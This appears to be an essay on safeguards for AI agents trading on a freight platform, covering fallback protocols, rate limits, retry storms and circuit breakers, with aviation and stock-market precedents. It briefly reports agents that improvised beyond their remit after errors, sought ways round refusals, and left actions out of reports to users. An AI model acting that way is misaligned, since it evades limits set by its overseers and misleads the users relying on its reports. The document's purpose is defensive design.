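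The experiments used broken web pages and files, not faulty partners. But when a haulier's system replies "booking not found", the buying agent receives much the same kind of message as the agents in the experiments did. It might improvise by booking a second lorry, messaging the driver directly or trying the haulier's private pages.

Stopping an agent after a fixed number of steps is a crude remedy. Jha and colleagues calculated that a ten-step limit would have prevented 20% of the meltdowns but cut off 11% of the successful error-free runs, while a three-step limit would have prevented 70% but cut off half of those runs. These figures suggest that the agent needs a fallback protocol that gives it something specific to do instead. RATION, which holds suspicious calls and prompts the agent to reconsider, reduced unsafe runs to zero in both re-tested scenarios. The best rival defence left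 3 of 12 runs unsafe in the missing-page scenario. The result is promising, but RATION's designers ran the test themselves, and zero unsafe runs in 12 is compatible with a true rate of about 20%.

### A fallback protocol in four steps

The protocol is a series of steps, each more burdensome than the last. The agent moves to the next step only if the current one has not settled the matter. On the freight platform, the steps could be as follows.

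1. Restate and confirm. The buying agent sends the booking back in a fixed format with the booking number, lorry, collection time, price and the party that has to act next. The haulier's agent must return the same fields filled in from its own records. A bare "yes" does not count, because an agent caught in a loop or copying its partner's words can produce one.
2. Drop to a simple procedure. Both agents stop negotiating in free text. They deal with one load and one slot at a time, at the listed price, and use only the messages "offer", "accept", "decline" and "cancel". Ordinary code can run this procedure on both sides without a language model.
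3. Settle open commitments. The agents close every unfinished booking between them by a written rule that both accepted when they joined the platform.
4. Disengage and notify. The buying agent starts no new business with this haulier and informs the haulier, the platform and the shipper. The notice lists what it has settled, what is still open and how dealings can resume.

Ordinary code should write the notice from the log, because the agents that Jha and colleagues tested often left out the actions their users most needed to know about.

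The rule for settling commitments has to depend on facts that both sides can read in the platform's record. Otherwise the agents will settle the same booking in different ways.

| State of the booking | Rule |
|---|---|
| On hold, with no confirmation | The hold lapses and the slot returns to the board |
| Confirmed, but the buyer has not paid | The booking stands until the deadline in the confirmation, then lapses without a fee |
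| Paid, but the lorry has not set off | The booking stands. If no lorry comes, the haulier owes a refund and the extra cost of a replacement |
| Lorry on the road or goods on board | The booking stands, and people settle any dispute afterwards |

Each step also tests the partner again. Suppose that 95% of failing partners and 2% of healthy ones fail to return a correct restatement. Of the 126 alarms in an ordinary hour, about 5.4 real ones and 2.4 false ones remain, so about 8 cases go on to the simple procedure. If failing and healthy partners fail that procedure at the same rates, about 5 cases reach settlement, and 99% of them are real. The agents then send 126 messages an hour, which use few resources, and take the more resource-intensive step of settlement only about five times.

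This calculation assumes that the tests fail independently, but often they won't. If a haulier's healthy agent writes dates in an unusual order, it will trigger the detector and then fail the restatement for the same reason. The simple procedure catches many such cases because it removes the free text that caused the trouble, but it would add nothing if it used the same date format.

The agents also need a rule for lifting restrictions, such as returning to normal dealing after three bookings without problems under the simple procedure. Without such a rule, a haulier that had problems one morning would stay on restricted terms indefinitely, or the agents would switch between normal and restricted terms with every message.

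### When each agent waits for the other

A protocol can get stuck, especially when different developers wrote its two halves. Suppose a buying agent holds a slot for collection at 15:00, but the haulier's agent confirms collection at 16:00. The buying agent restates the booking with the 15:00 time and waits for a corrected confirmation. The haulier's agent treats the restatement as an acceptance and waits for payment.

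Both developers have set a timeout, a limit on how long the agent waits before it does something else. The buying agent sends a reminder every eight minutes. The haulier's agent releases the slot after ten minutes without a message from the buyer, because its developer didn't want to drop customers who were still in touch. The reminders go out at 14:10, 14:18 and 14:26, so the haulier's agent never releases the slot. The platform's automatic lapse doesn't help, since it applies only to unconfirmed holds and this one is recorded as confirmed. The slot stays locked until somebody notices.

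If the haulier's developer removed the restart, the agent would release the slot at 14:12. The buying agent would still list the lorry as booked and would find out only when it sent its next reminder.

Three additions to the protocol prevent this. Every message names the party that has to act next, so the haulier's agent must answer a restatement with all the fields. The platform sets one deadline for both sides as a time of day, here 14:12, and reminders don't change it. If the deadline passes without a matching confirmation, the platform returns the slot to the board and tells both agents.

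A deadline leaves one more gap. The haulier's agent might send the corrected confirmation at 14:11:59, and the buying agent might receive it at 14:12:01, after booking another lorry. Asking for an acknowledgement doesn't close the gap, because the acknowledgement can arrive late too, and so can an acknowledgement of that. Computer scientists call this the two generals problem. If any message can be lost, no number of messages makes both sides certain that they agree.

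The platform can avoid this problem by keeping the only authoritative record. A confirmation is valid if the platform stamped it before 14:12, and each agent reads the record after the deadline before acting on the outcome. Agents that deal directly have no such record, so their developers can only decide in advance who bears the loss when a message arrives late, for example by making the haulier responsible for proving delivery.

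### Pilots who lose radio contact

Aviation has a fallback protocol for partners who can't exchange messages. In cloud, pilots fly under instrument flight rules, and air traffic controllers keep the aircraft apart by radio. If a pilot's radio fails, the pilot can't receive instructions or state intentions.

American regulations settle in advance what a pilot flying on instruments must do if the radio fails. Under section 91.185 of title 14 (eCFR, *IFR operations*), a pilot who is in clear weather, or reaches it, must continue by sight and land as soon as practicable. Other pilots must follow set rules on their route, their altitude, and when to leave the point to which they were cleared.

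- Route: the pilot flies the last route the controller assigned. An aircraft that was following headings from the controller goes directly to the point those headings were leading to. If the controller had assigned no route, the pilot takes the one the controller had said to expect, and failing that, the one in the flight plan.
- Altitude: on each stretch of the route, the pilot flies at the highest of three altitudes, namely the one last assigned, the minimum for instrument flight there, and any the controller had said to expect.
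- When to leave: a clearance takes an aircraft only as far as a certain point, its clearance limit. If an approach to landing begins there, the pilot starts down as near as possible to the time at which the controller had said to expect a further clearance, or, without such a time, at the estimated time of arrival. If no approach begins there, the pilot leaves at the expected time, or on reaching the point if there was none, flies to a place where an approach does begin, and starts down as near as possible to the estimated arrival time.

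Suppose a controller has assigned 6,000 feet and mentioned no other altitude. The pilot climbs to 7,000 feet on a stretch where that is the minimum, then returns to 6,000 when the minimum drops again. If the controller had said to expect 10,000 feet, the pilot would fly at 10,000 throughout.

The rule for pilots who lose radio contact isn't always best for the pilot. An aircraft with a tailwind may arrive early, and the crew might prefer to land at once. The rule has them wait until the estimated time, because the controller will have cleared the way by then. *Two-way Radio Communications Failure*, guidance from the FAA, the American aviation regulator, states that controllers will provide service on the basis that the pilot is following this rule, section 91.185. The rule is useful largely because the controller can predict the aircraft's path and move other traffic out of it.

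Freight agents can copy two features of how aviation handles radio failure. First, controllers give the expected time for a further clearance while the radio still works, so the pilot already has it if the radio later fails. A haulier's confirmation could likewise state, "If you hear nothing more, the lorry leaves at 14:30." A buyer who then loses contact can have the goods ready, because both sides have agreed what silence means. Second, neither the pilot nor the controller needs to know why the radio failed. The same commitments hold whether the haulier's agent has crashed, lost its connection or got stuck in a loop.

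The benefit of predictability is easy to underrate. If a buyer and a haulier lose contact over an unpaid booking, each may decide sensibly but separately whether it still stands. If each is equally likely to decide either way, they will disagree about half of these bookings, and either a lorry will arrive with nothing to collect or a load will be left waiting. A fixed rule that such bookings lapse will sometimes cancel a good one, but it never leaves the two with different answers.

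The FAA says in its manual for pilots, reproduced in Angle of Attack's *AIM DECODED*, that it is virtually impossible to write procedures for every radio failure. It expects pilots to use good judgement in situations the regulation doesn't cover, and lets them break the rules as far as an emergency requires. Given how language-model agents recover from errors, a freight agent that faces a situation its written rules don't cover should take its safe default and pass the matter to a person.

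### Partners who share no protocol

On the open internet, an agent may meet a partner with which it has no prior agreement. Two research fields study how agents can cooperate with unfamiliar partners. In ad hoc teamwork, an agent joins teammates it has never trained with. A common method is to keep several models of how a teammate might behave, update the probability of each as the teammate acts, and choose the action that works best given those probabilities. In zero-shot coordination, researchers train agents separately and then test them together without practice. Agents that learn only by playing with copies of themselves often develop private conventions and do badly with strangers. Training methods can discourage such conventions by penalising them or making them useless if a stranger could not work them out.

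A fallback should be the option an unfamiliar partner is most likely to expect. For example, "the booking as last confirmed in writing stands" is a better rule for strangers than "the booking moves to the next half-hour", even if the new time would suit more people.

Both fields mostly assume that partners want the same result. Buyers and hauliers both want the load to move but want different prices, and a strange message might be a mistake, a bluff or an attempt to cheat.

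### How much to risk on a prediction

After enough dealings with a haulier's agent, a buying agent may predict its behaviour well. For example, it may notice that the haulier always drops its price at the third request. Acting on the prediction could save money, but if the prediction is wrong, or the haulier has set a trap, the buying agent could do worse than if it had ignored the pattern. *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2015) analyses how far an agent can exploit an opponent's predictable behaviour without giving up its guaranteed payoff.

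The setting is a repeated two-player zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other side's loss. Such a game has a value, the average payoff a player can guarantee whatever the opponent does, based on the same worst-case reasoning as the maximin default. Jeary and Turrini (2023) report in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* that Ganzfried and Sandholm conjectured that no player could exploit an opponent without risking this value, and then disproved the conjecture.

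Their solution relies on gifts. An opponent makes a gift when it chooses a move that gives the player more than the value even though the player is using its guaranteed strategy. The player keeps a running total of these gifts and may stake that much, and no more, on a prediction:

*k*(next) = *k* + *u* − *v*

*k* is the budget, *v* is the value and *u* is the player's expected payoff in this round given the opponent's actual move. The player may use a riskier strategy only if its worst case is at most *k* below *v*.

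For example, suppose a buyer's agent and a haulier's agent repeatedly divide a fixed £20 saving, and neither can walk away. The buyer's guaranteed strategy yields £10 a round on average. The haulier's agent makes mistakes in the first three rounds, and the buyer's expected shares are £12, £13 and £11, so the budget is £2 + £3 + £1 = £6. The buyer's agent now considers a strategy that yields £18 if the haulier's agent repeats its mistake but only £5 in the worst case. This risks £5 of the guaranteed £10, which the budget covers. If the worst happens, the budget falls to £6 + £5 − £10 = £1, and the buyer's agent has to go back to its guaranteed strategy. Its expected total after four rounds is then £41, still above the guaranteed £40.

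Luck doesn't count towards the budget. If the buyer's agent wins £20 in a round because its own random choice turned out well, but its expected share against that move was £12, it adds only the £2 by which that share exceeds its £10 guarantee. If luck counted, the agent could risk its lucky winnings and end up below its guarantee on average.

Some games, such as rock-paper-scissors, have no gifts. A player who picks each move a third of the time breaks even on average against any opponent, even one who always plays rock. The player's budget stays at zero, so they can never safely switch to paper.

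The guarantee becomes much weaker in a real market. With more than two players, there may be no strategy that secures a good result against all the others together. Jeary and Turrini say that even in very small zero-sum games with several players, it is an open question which strategy counts as optimal. A freight buyer deals with many hauliers and competes with 999 other buyers, any of whom can take the slot it wants.

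Freight is not zero-sum either. A completed booking benefits both sides, and the worst a haulier can do to a buyer is often to refuse to deal, which hurts the haulier as well. If the buyer measures its winnings against that worst case, every ordinary booking counts as a gift. Suppose a normal booking is worth £50 to the buyer and a refusal is worth nothing. After ten bookings, the rule would let the buyer stake £500 on a hunch about the next one. The rule's guarantee would still hold, but it would only ensure that the buyer ends up no worse off than if the haulier had refused every booking.

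Damer and Gini's *Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games* covers games that are not zero-sum. An agent sets a safety margin and combines it with its confidence in a prediction to balance exploiting the prediction against protecting its worst case. *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) extends to games with several players by assuming that each opponent follows a known model with a certain probability, but a buyer has no such model of a haulier's agent in a crisis that has never occurred. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) calculates the exact worst case before each risk, but only in games small enough for a computer to solve completely, and the freight market is far too large.

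Exploitation can also cause trouble. If a buyer's agent suddenly starts pressing a haulier's weakness, the change may set off the haulier's detector. The haulier's agent then restates, simplifies and perhaps disengages, which the buyer's agent treats as strange behaviour in turn. The buyer may lose a supplier on the freight platform, whereas in a zero-sum game it would lose nothing because it could never have gained from the haulier's goodwill.

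Designers can still use the bookkeeping if they replace the theoretical worst case with a floor they choose. Suppose a shipper saves £5 per booking through the simple procedure, compared with using its old broker, and £15 through a more flexible deal with a familiar haulier. After each flexible deal, the agent adds the £10 difference to that haulier's budget. After twelve such deals, it may risk £120 on an unusual offer from the same haulier, such as a cheaper lorry that it would have to replace if the offer fell through. The £5 floor is an estimate, because the haulier could also fail during the simple procedure, but the limit still stops an agent from risking a large sum on a partner it has hardly dealt with.

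## Setting rate limits

An agent that risks little with each partner can still run up a large loss by quickly making the same mistake with many partners. A rate limit limits such losses by capping how many actions the agent can take in a given period.

Rate limits are useful to designers who have no incident data because they limit harm whatever its cause. To set one, a designer needs to know how much harm an action can do, how long people take to stop an agent that is going wrong, and how many actions agents take on an ordinary day. A platform can find out all of this before any crisis. But rate limits work only against harm from agents doing too much, so they can't help when a buyer's agent and a haulier's agent each wait for the other to commit.

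### The token bucket

The simplest limit is a count per clock hour, such as at most 12 bookings between nine and ten o'clock. But this allows an agent to make 12 bookings at 9:59 and another 12 at 10:00.

Engineers usually avoid this with a token bucket. Each agent has a bucket that holds at most *b* tokens, and the platform adds tokens at a steady rate *r* until the bucket is full. Every booking uses up one token, and the platform refuses bookings while the bucket is empty. In a period of length *T*, the agent can spend the tokens it had at the start, at most *b*, and those that arrived during the period, at most *rT*. The number of bookings, *N*, therefore has an upper bound:

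*N* ≤ *b* + *rT*

Suppose *b* is 10 and *r* is 12 an hour, twice an agent's normal booking rate. An agent that has been idle for an hour can book ten loads at once and then one every five minutes. If people need 30 minutes to notice that it is malfunctioning and stop it, it can make at most 10 + 12 × 0.5 = 16 bookings, worth £8,000 at the average price. An agent working normally makes about three in that time, so the limit would rarely delay its bookings.

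The £8,000 figure assumes normal prices. If a bidding war triples them, 16 bookings cost £24,000. The platform can cap the spending by counting the tokens in pounds, with a bucket of £5,000 that refills at £6,000 an hour. The agent can then commit at most £8,000 in half an hour, whatever the prices.

### Why the total needs its own limit

If all 1,000 agents use their full allowance, they can make 16,000 bookings worth £8m in half an hour, compared with £1.5m in a normal half hour. A limit per agent would not slow the storm scramble, because each agent needs only three holds to help lock the whole board and its bucket allows ten.

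The platform therefore also needs to cap the agents' combined total, counting holds as well as bookings. A cap of 200 a minute, twice the normal rate, would limit them to 6,000 bookings in half an hour, worth £3m.

This cap also gives people time to step in. Without it, the agents' opening bursts alone could total 10,000 requests and use up the 3,000 slots on the board almost at once. Under the cap, buyers take at most 200 slots a minute while hauliers add 100, so the board lasts at least 30 minutes, which is as long as people need.

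With only a cap on the total, the fastest agents would use it up. Ten agents that each sent 20 requests a minute would leave nothing for the other 990. The limit per agent prevents most of this. Once the cap takes effect, the platform can also serve waiting agents in turn. With 1,000 agents waiting, each would get one booking every five minutes.

### Working backwards from a tolerable loss

So far the limit has come first and the loss has followed from it. Designers can also start from the loss. If *L* is the largest loss the platform will accept in one crisis, *c* is what a mistaken booking costs and *T* is the time it takes to stop the agents, the cap on the total is:

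*R* = *L* / (*c* × *T*)

A mistaken booking usually costs less than its full price, since the haulier can often resell the slot. Suppose each one costs £200, the platform will accept a loss of £600,000, and stopping the agents takes 30 minutes. The cap is then 100 bookings a minute. That is the normal rate, so the platform would refuse genuine bookings in every busier-than-average minute. Accepting a loss of £1.2m or finding a way to stop the agents in 15 minutes would allow a cap of 200.

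The £200 is the least reliable figure here. In a crisis, many buyers cancel at once and hauliers can't resell all the slots, so the designers should use a pessimistic estimate.

A shipper can do the same for its own agent. If the shipper can afford £5,000 of unwanted bookings at full price, the agent may make ten before somebody stops it. If stopping it takes half an hour, the refill allows six of these, which leaves a burst of four. That is too few for a shipper who books eight loads first thing every morning. If the shipper can stop the agent within ten minutes, the refill adds only two bookings and the burst can be eight.

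The platform's engineers can check whether a limit is too tight by running last month's bookings through it and counting how many genuine ones it would have refused.

### Knight Capital's missing limit

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of the trading in American listed shares, lost more than $460m after 45 minutes of unintended trading. The cause was a fault in one firm's software rather than an interaction between agents, but a limit on the firm's total trading would still have contained the losses. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) describes what happened. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

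Knight had been installing new code on eight servers that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges, but a technician missed one server. That server still contained code Knight had stopped using in 2003, and a marker on the new orders switched the old code on. The old code had once counted the shares it bought and stopped when it had filled the customer's order, but Knight had moved the counter in 2005 without retesting the code, so the server kept sending orders. It turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades, about 1,500 a second. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half the trading while the price moved by over 10%.

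Knight had a $2m limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but nothing stopped the orders when the account exceeded it. Knight ended up with $3.5bn of shares it had bought and $3.15bn of shares it had sold without owning them, together more than 3,000 times the limit. If these positions grew at a steady rate, they passed $2m in about a second.

Senior staff saw the positions growing on a monitoring screen, but the screen did not display the limits or raise an alarm. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. While trying to fix the problem, its staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which switched on the old code there too.

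Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, already prohibited this. It dates from November 2010 and had been fully in force since November 2011. The rule requires brokers to have controls that stop any order that would push a customer, or the firm itself, past an overall limit on credit or capital (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011). Knight had reviewed its controls and concluded that it complied. In that review, it mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but did not consider what would happen if the order-sending system itself went wrong. Knight paid a $12m penalty in the first enforcement action under the rule, according to an SEC press release (2013).

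The five duty staff could not have done better by watching a screen than Knight's staff did, so a limit on the freight platform must be part of the code that accepts bookings. The code can then refuse the next booking without waiting for a person.

Knight also had incident data but made poor use of it. In October 2011 one of its trading desks used leftover test data to set prices and lost nearly $7.5m. Knight changed that system and added a checklist item, but did not consider whether the firm could stop mistaken orders from any system, whatever their cause. A cap on total exposure does this, and a designer could have set one without knowing about either accident.

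### Congestion collapse and retry storms

When a platform refuses a request, the agent usually tries again. Retries can do more damage than the original problem, as engineers learned from the early internet in 1986.

In October 1986, the data rate between Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory and the University of California, Berkeley, 400 yards apart, fell from 32,000 bits a second to 40. In *Congestion Avoidance and Control* (1988), Jacobson calls this the first of a series of "congestion collapses". He and his colleague Michael Karels found that the networking software in Berkeley's version of Unix was misbehaving, and that they could tune it to work better on a bad network.

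This type of collapse reinforces itself. Routers, the machines that pass data along, queue packets when a link is busy and discard them when the queue is full. A computer that gets no acknowledgement in time sends the packet again. The extra copies lengthen the queues, so more acknowledgements arrive late and more computers resend. Eventually the links carry mostly copies. This happens even though resending is the right response to an occasional lost packet.

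The remedy was to make each sender slow down when the network shows signs of strain. A sender that gets no acknowledgement doubles its waiting time before each new attempt, which engineers call exponential backoff. It also starts slowly, speeds up in steps while acknowledgements keep coming, and cuts its rate sharply when it loses a packet. According to ESnet's *Unjamming the Information Superhighway and saving the Internet*, the solution is still in use. This safeguard was added only after the collapse, but it shows that simple rules in the senders' own software can protect a network that nobody runs as a whole.

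In 1994 Brakmo and Peterson proposed that senders treat growing delays as an early warning of congestion, since delays grow before any packet is lost. Systems Approach's *How Congestion Control Saved the Internet* describes this as one of the biggest advances since 1988. A buying agent could likewise slow down when the platform's replies start to take longer, before the platform refuses a request.

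The same problem now occurs between computer services, where engineers call it a retry storm. *Congestion Avoidance and Control*, a 2015 blog post named after Jacobson's paper, applies the paper's lessons to these retries. Suppose the freight platform's booking server fails for a few minutes and all 1,000 agents try again every ten seconds. They send 6,000 requests a minute, 60 times the normal rate, and may crash the server again as soon as it restarts. Retries also multiply across layers of software. If the agent, its booking tool and the underlying network library each try three times, a single booking can become 27 requests.

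Agents that fail at the same moment and only double their wait after each failure will keep retrying together. If the first wait is 10 seconds, 1,000 agents send 1,000 requests at once after 10 seconds, again 20 seconds later, and again 40 seconds after that. Each agent should instead pick its wait at random between zero and a maximum that doubles after every failure. To keep 1,000 waiting agents within the cap of 200 requests a minute, the waits must spread over at least five minutes. A maximum that starts at 10 seconds reaches 320 seconds at the sixth attempt, and the agents then send about 190 requests a minute.

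A platform can also tell a refused agent when to return, but it has to stagger these times, just as it staggers the expiry of holds. Some agents may not wait, because retrying immediately may get them the slot. The platform can remove this advantage by deducting a token for every early retry.

Retries can also cause double bookings, because an agent that gets no reply doesn't know whether its booking went through. *OpenPort Protocol* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a specification for how applications should let AI agents use their functions, requires a reference number that stays the same across retries, so that the server can recognise a repeated request and avoid carrying it out twice.

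### How limits backfire, and the usual replies

One owner can run many agents. Reid and colleagues cite security researchers who linked the more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook to only about 17,000 people, an average of about 88 agents each. On the freight platform, an owner with 88 agents could make 1,408 bookings in half an hour, worth £704,000, without any agent exceeding its limit. The usual fix is to apply the limit to the owner. Reid and colleagues warn that checks based on identity documents or phone numbers don't scale easily, but a freight platform already bills its customers, which helps it identify them. Brokers who book for many shippers need a higher limit, which the platform could tie to a deposit. The cap on total bookings works even if identity checks fail, because it counts every booking regardless of owner.

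Some securities firms still rely on several separate controls and fail to notice when one customer sends too many messages across different connections and trading venues. FINRA, the body that supervises American brokers, includes this failure in its list of findings, *Market Access Rule*.

A limit can also block the messages that would end a crisis. If cancellations also used tokens, an agent that had just placed ten holds would have an empty bucket. With one new token every five minutes, it would need 50 minutes to release them all, which would prolong the hoarding. Cancellations should therefore have their own reserved capacity. If the platform wants buyers to be able to return 3,000 holds within ten minutes, it has to handle 300 cancellations a minute on top of the 200 bookings. Cancelling must not give back the token spent on the booking, or an agent could hold and cancel slots endlessly.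 The restatements and notices in a fallback protocol also need an allowance.

Some customers need more capacity in an emergency. After the storm, a hospital group might need 40 lorries within an hour when its agent's limit allows 22. The platform could reserve 20 of the 200 bookings a minute for urgent loads. It would have to approve customers for this reserve in advance, since any agent can label its load urgent. Staff could also raise a customer's limit for a few hours. FINRA has found firms that raise limits temporarily without making sure they return to their old values. It recommends written approval and checks on any automatic reset. It also describes "soft" blocks, which staff can release after a review, and "hard" blocks, which stop an order outright.

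Every exemption needs its own limit. One of Knight's checks capped the price of an order, but it exempted orders for the opening auction that arrived before the market opened, including the 212 orders that started the trouble.

Agents may also look for a way round a refusal, as some did in the "too many requests" experiments. Clear refusals help. Zhu and colleagues require a fixed code that software can read, and recommend that servers add guidance on when to try again. A limit should also be out of the agent's reach. Di Maio (2026), in *Safe and Ethical Open-Source Agent Architectures*, proposes that developers store an agent's limits where the agent cannot change them, and that the gateway connecting it to the outside world enforce its own hard cap. The freight platform's limits are on its own server, so a buying agent can't edit them, but it could still book on a haulier's website. A spending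 limit in the shipper's payment system would cover bookings made either way.

### Compulsory delays and quotas

Reid and colleagues propose further controls for shared platforms, including a compulsory delay between an agent's decision and its effect on the market. The delay is meant to give sellers, regulators and other agents time to respond before a feedback loop builds up. Suppose a haulier with 20 free lorries cuts its price and 300 agents try to switch to it. With a ten-minute delay, the haulier sees the requests and can raise its price or turn most of them down before any load has moved.

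A delay can also make things worse if agents can't see one another's pending requests, because the low price stays on display for ten minutes and more agents join the queue. The platform should therefore publish the number of requests waiting and let agents withdraw without penalty. Delaying every booking would also tie up a third of the board, since at 100 bookings a minute, a ten-minute delay would hold 1,000 slots at all times. It makes more sense to delay only switches between hauliers, and only when many agents switch at once.

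A quota limits the total amount of a shared resource each participant may take, regardless of how quickly they take it. Reid and colleagues point to research on fisheries, pastures and similar commons, which people have sustained through monitoring, enforceable quotas and penalties that rise with repeated offences. In a storm, the platform could divide the slots in proportion to each shipper's loads in the previous month, so that a shipper with 2% of the loads could hold 60 of the 3,000 slots. This favours established customers and ignores who needs a lorry most. A fee that rises with each extra hold would let shippers show how urgent their loads are, but it sets no firm limit, and a rich shipper could outbid a hospital.

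Di Maio suggests limiting how often an agent may deal with the same outside party within a few minutes. An agent that reaches the limit would pause and alert its owner. The gateway would also watch for actions that converge on one target. On the freight platform, such a rule would protect a small haulier from hundreds of simultaneous enquiries.

Some of these measures have been tried much more than others. Web services use rate limits and backoff every day, and American brokers have had to cap their total exposure since 2011. Zhu and colleagues have built a working version of their specification and tested that the software conforms to it. Di Maio's note is a discussion draft with no official standing, written for two groups at the World Wide Web Consortium, which develops web standards. For compulsory delays, Reid and colleagues cite an economics paper by Hadfield and Koh, not a trial. Some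 share exchanges delay incoming orders to reduce the advantage of the fastest traders, but only for a fraction of a millisecond, which is far too short for a haulier or a regulator to react. The freight platform could test a longer delay by applying it to switches on a few routes and comparing prices and cancellations there with those on similar routes without a delay.

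## Setting circuit breakers

A circuit breaker can be far more drastic than a cap on bookings, because the breaker acts only when it trips, while the cap applies all day, whether or not anything is wrong.

The designers of a circuit breaker have to decide what it measures, what threshold triggers it, how much activity it stops and for how long, how activity restarts, and who may override it. Stock exchanges have been making these choices since 1988 and have revised several of them after a halt went badly. Software engineers use a simpler version that a developer can build into a single agent.

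### Closed, open and half-open

A software circuit breaker is a small piece of code between a program and a service it calls. As in an electrical circuit, "closed" means the calls go through.

- **Closed:** requests go through, and the breaker counts how many fail.
- **Open:** once failures reach the threshold, the breaker refuses further requests and returns a prepared fallback answer, such as "this haulier is unavailable".
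- **Half-open:** after a cool-down period, the breaker lets a trial request through. If it succeeds the breaker closes, and if it fails the breaker opens again.

Opening the breaker stops the program from waiting for answers that won't come and gives the failing service time to recover. In eight of the ten timeout incidents that *Compound AI System Reliability* analyses, waiting on a single slow tool cut the whole system's throughput by 60–80% within minutes.

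The same study tested a breaker on a six-component system in which a language model answered questions using a document store and a set of tools. The researchers injected 23 kinds of fault, such as delays that grew by 200 milliseconds at a time, and ran each scenario 100 times with the breaker and 100 times without it. The breaker opened after 5 failures in 30 seconds and stayed open for 30 seconds. It reduced the average number of components a fault spread to from 3.8 to 0.4, a cut of 89%. Checking the threshold added less than two milliseconds to a request.

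The researchers tested one system under controlled conditions, using faults from their own list of known failures, and they caution that the figures are only indicative. They also found that a breaker has to monitor answer quality as well as error codes, because most AI failures return a success code along with bad content.

The freight platform couldn't copy the setting of 5 failures in 30 seconds. A buying agent books once every ten minutes, so unless it kept retrying it would never have five failures in half a minute. Even a haulier that receives 2% of all bookings gets only two requests a minute. A rule such as "three of the last five requests failed" would suit the platform better. The platform should also send the trial requests itself, since 1,000 agents with identical cool-downs would all test a recovering haulier at once.

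To stop hoarding, the platform needs a breaker that measures the state of the whole market, as stock exchanges do. A breaker that counts failures would not work, because every request for a hold succeeds even as the board empties.

### Stock-market halts since 1987

On 19 October 1987, the Dow Jones index of 30 large American companies fell by 508 points, or 22.6%. A presidential commission recommended coordinated halts, and the first rules took effect a year later. Under these rules, a fall of 250 points stopped trading for an hour, and a fall of 400 points stopped it for two hours. The Dow was then a little above 2,100, so 250 points was nearly 12%.

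The breaker first tripped on 27 October 1997. The exchanges had raised the thresholds to 350 and 550 points, but the Dow had more than tripled, so a 350-point fall was only 4.5%. Trading stopped at about 2:35 p.m. for half an hour. When it resumed, the index fell another 200 points in about 25 minutes and the market closed for the day. The Dow regained 337 of its 554 lost points the next day. In 1998 the exchanges switched to percentages, with thresholds at 10%, 20% and 30%.

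Those thresholds did nothing in the flash crash of 6 May 2010. According to the joint report of the two American market regulators, an investment firm was using an algorithm to sell 75,000 stock-index futures contracts worth about $4.1bn. The algorithm sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency trading firms bought some of the contracts, then traded them back and forth among themselves. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts, while their combined holdings grew by only about 200. The extra volume made the algorithm sell faster. Economists still disagree about how much that seller contributed to the crash, but the episode is the clearest precedent for an interaction crisis, since programs from different firms drove prices down by responding to one another.

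The futures price fell by more than 5% in under five minutes. A rule at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then paused trading in the contract for five seconds, and the price began to recover. Many individual shares had no comparable protection. Some traded for a cent and others for $100,000, and the exchanges later cancelled trades made at prices more than 60% away from earlier ones. The Dow fell by about 9% at most, just short of the 10% threshold for stopping trading, and after 2:30 p.m. even a 10% fall would not have stopped it.

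Regulators responded with a breaker for each share, known as limit up-limit down, which exchanges introduced from April 2013. A share may trade only within a band around its average price over the previous five minutes. For most large companies, the band is 5% either way. If quotes stay at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes. Regulators also changed the market-wide thresholds to falls of 7%, 13% and 20% in the S&P 500, a broader index. The first two stop trading for 15 minutes and the third closes the market for the day.

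On 24 August 2015, after steep falls in Asian markets, the new breakers halted trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and funds. Most of these were exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of shares and trade like shares. Dealers value a fund from the shares it holds, so when some of those shares had halted or not yet opened, dealers traded less and the fund's price moved sharply and hit the limit of its price band. Many securities reopened and halted again almost immediately.

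China's market-wide breaker lasted four trading days. From 1 January 2016, a move of 5% in the main index of large companies stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a move of 7% closed the market for the day. On 4 January, the index's move reached 7% about seven minutes after trading resumed from the first halt. On 7 January, it reached 7% about two minutes after trading resumed, and the market closed after barely 15 minutes of trading in total. The regulator suspended the breaker that evening.

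The American breaker tripped four times in March 2020, on the 9th, 12th, 16th and 18th, as the pandemic spread. Each time, the S&P 500 had fallen by 7% and trading stopped for 15 minutes. After trading resumed, the index did not fall as far as the next threshold, 13%. A working group of exchanges and trading firms later concluded that the halts had worked as intended and that the thresholds should not change.

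### What to measure

An exchange can base its circuit breakers on a price index, which updates continuously and is hard for one trader to move. The freight platform has no such index, but its logs contain several measures that might work instead.

| Quantity | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Booking requests per minute | A sudden scramble, whatever the cause | Hoarding that builds up slowly |
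| Share of slots on hold but unpaid | Hoarding, and pairs of agents waiting for each other | A bidding war over slots that agents pay for |
| Average price against the same hour last week | A bidding war | Hoarding at list prices |
| Share of bookings cancelled or moved within an hour | Mass switching and late cancellations | The first minutes of a scramble |

Using all four would cover most of the dangers in the platform's hazard analysis, but each one adds false trips. If each independently gave a false trip once every 100 days, the platform would halt needlessly about once every 25 days.

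A breaker on booking requests has to count refused requests as well as accepted ones. If the platform accepts at most 200 bookings and holds a minute, a breaker that counts only accepted requests and has a threshold above 200 a minute would never trip, however many agents are trying.

The platform also has to prevent one owner from stopping the market alone. An owner whose 88 agents each hold ten slots has 880 slots, or 29% of the board. The platform could therefore count at most 60 slots, 2% of the board, per owner. It would then take at least 30 owners to push the measured share to 60%. The cap also helps the platform distinguish an interaction crisis from a fault by one runaway owner, which it can deal with by limiting that owner.

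### Where to set the threshold

Suppose the designers set the breaker to trip at 150 booking requests per minute, 50% above the normal 100. If the 1,000 agents book independently at random moments, the count follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for independent events, with a standard deviation of 10 (the square root of the mean). The chance of 150 or more requests in a given minute is about 1.9 in a million. Over eight-hour days of 480 minutes each, the breaker would trip by chance about once in 1,000 days.

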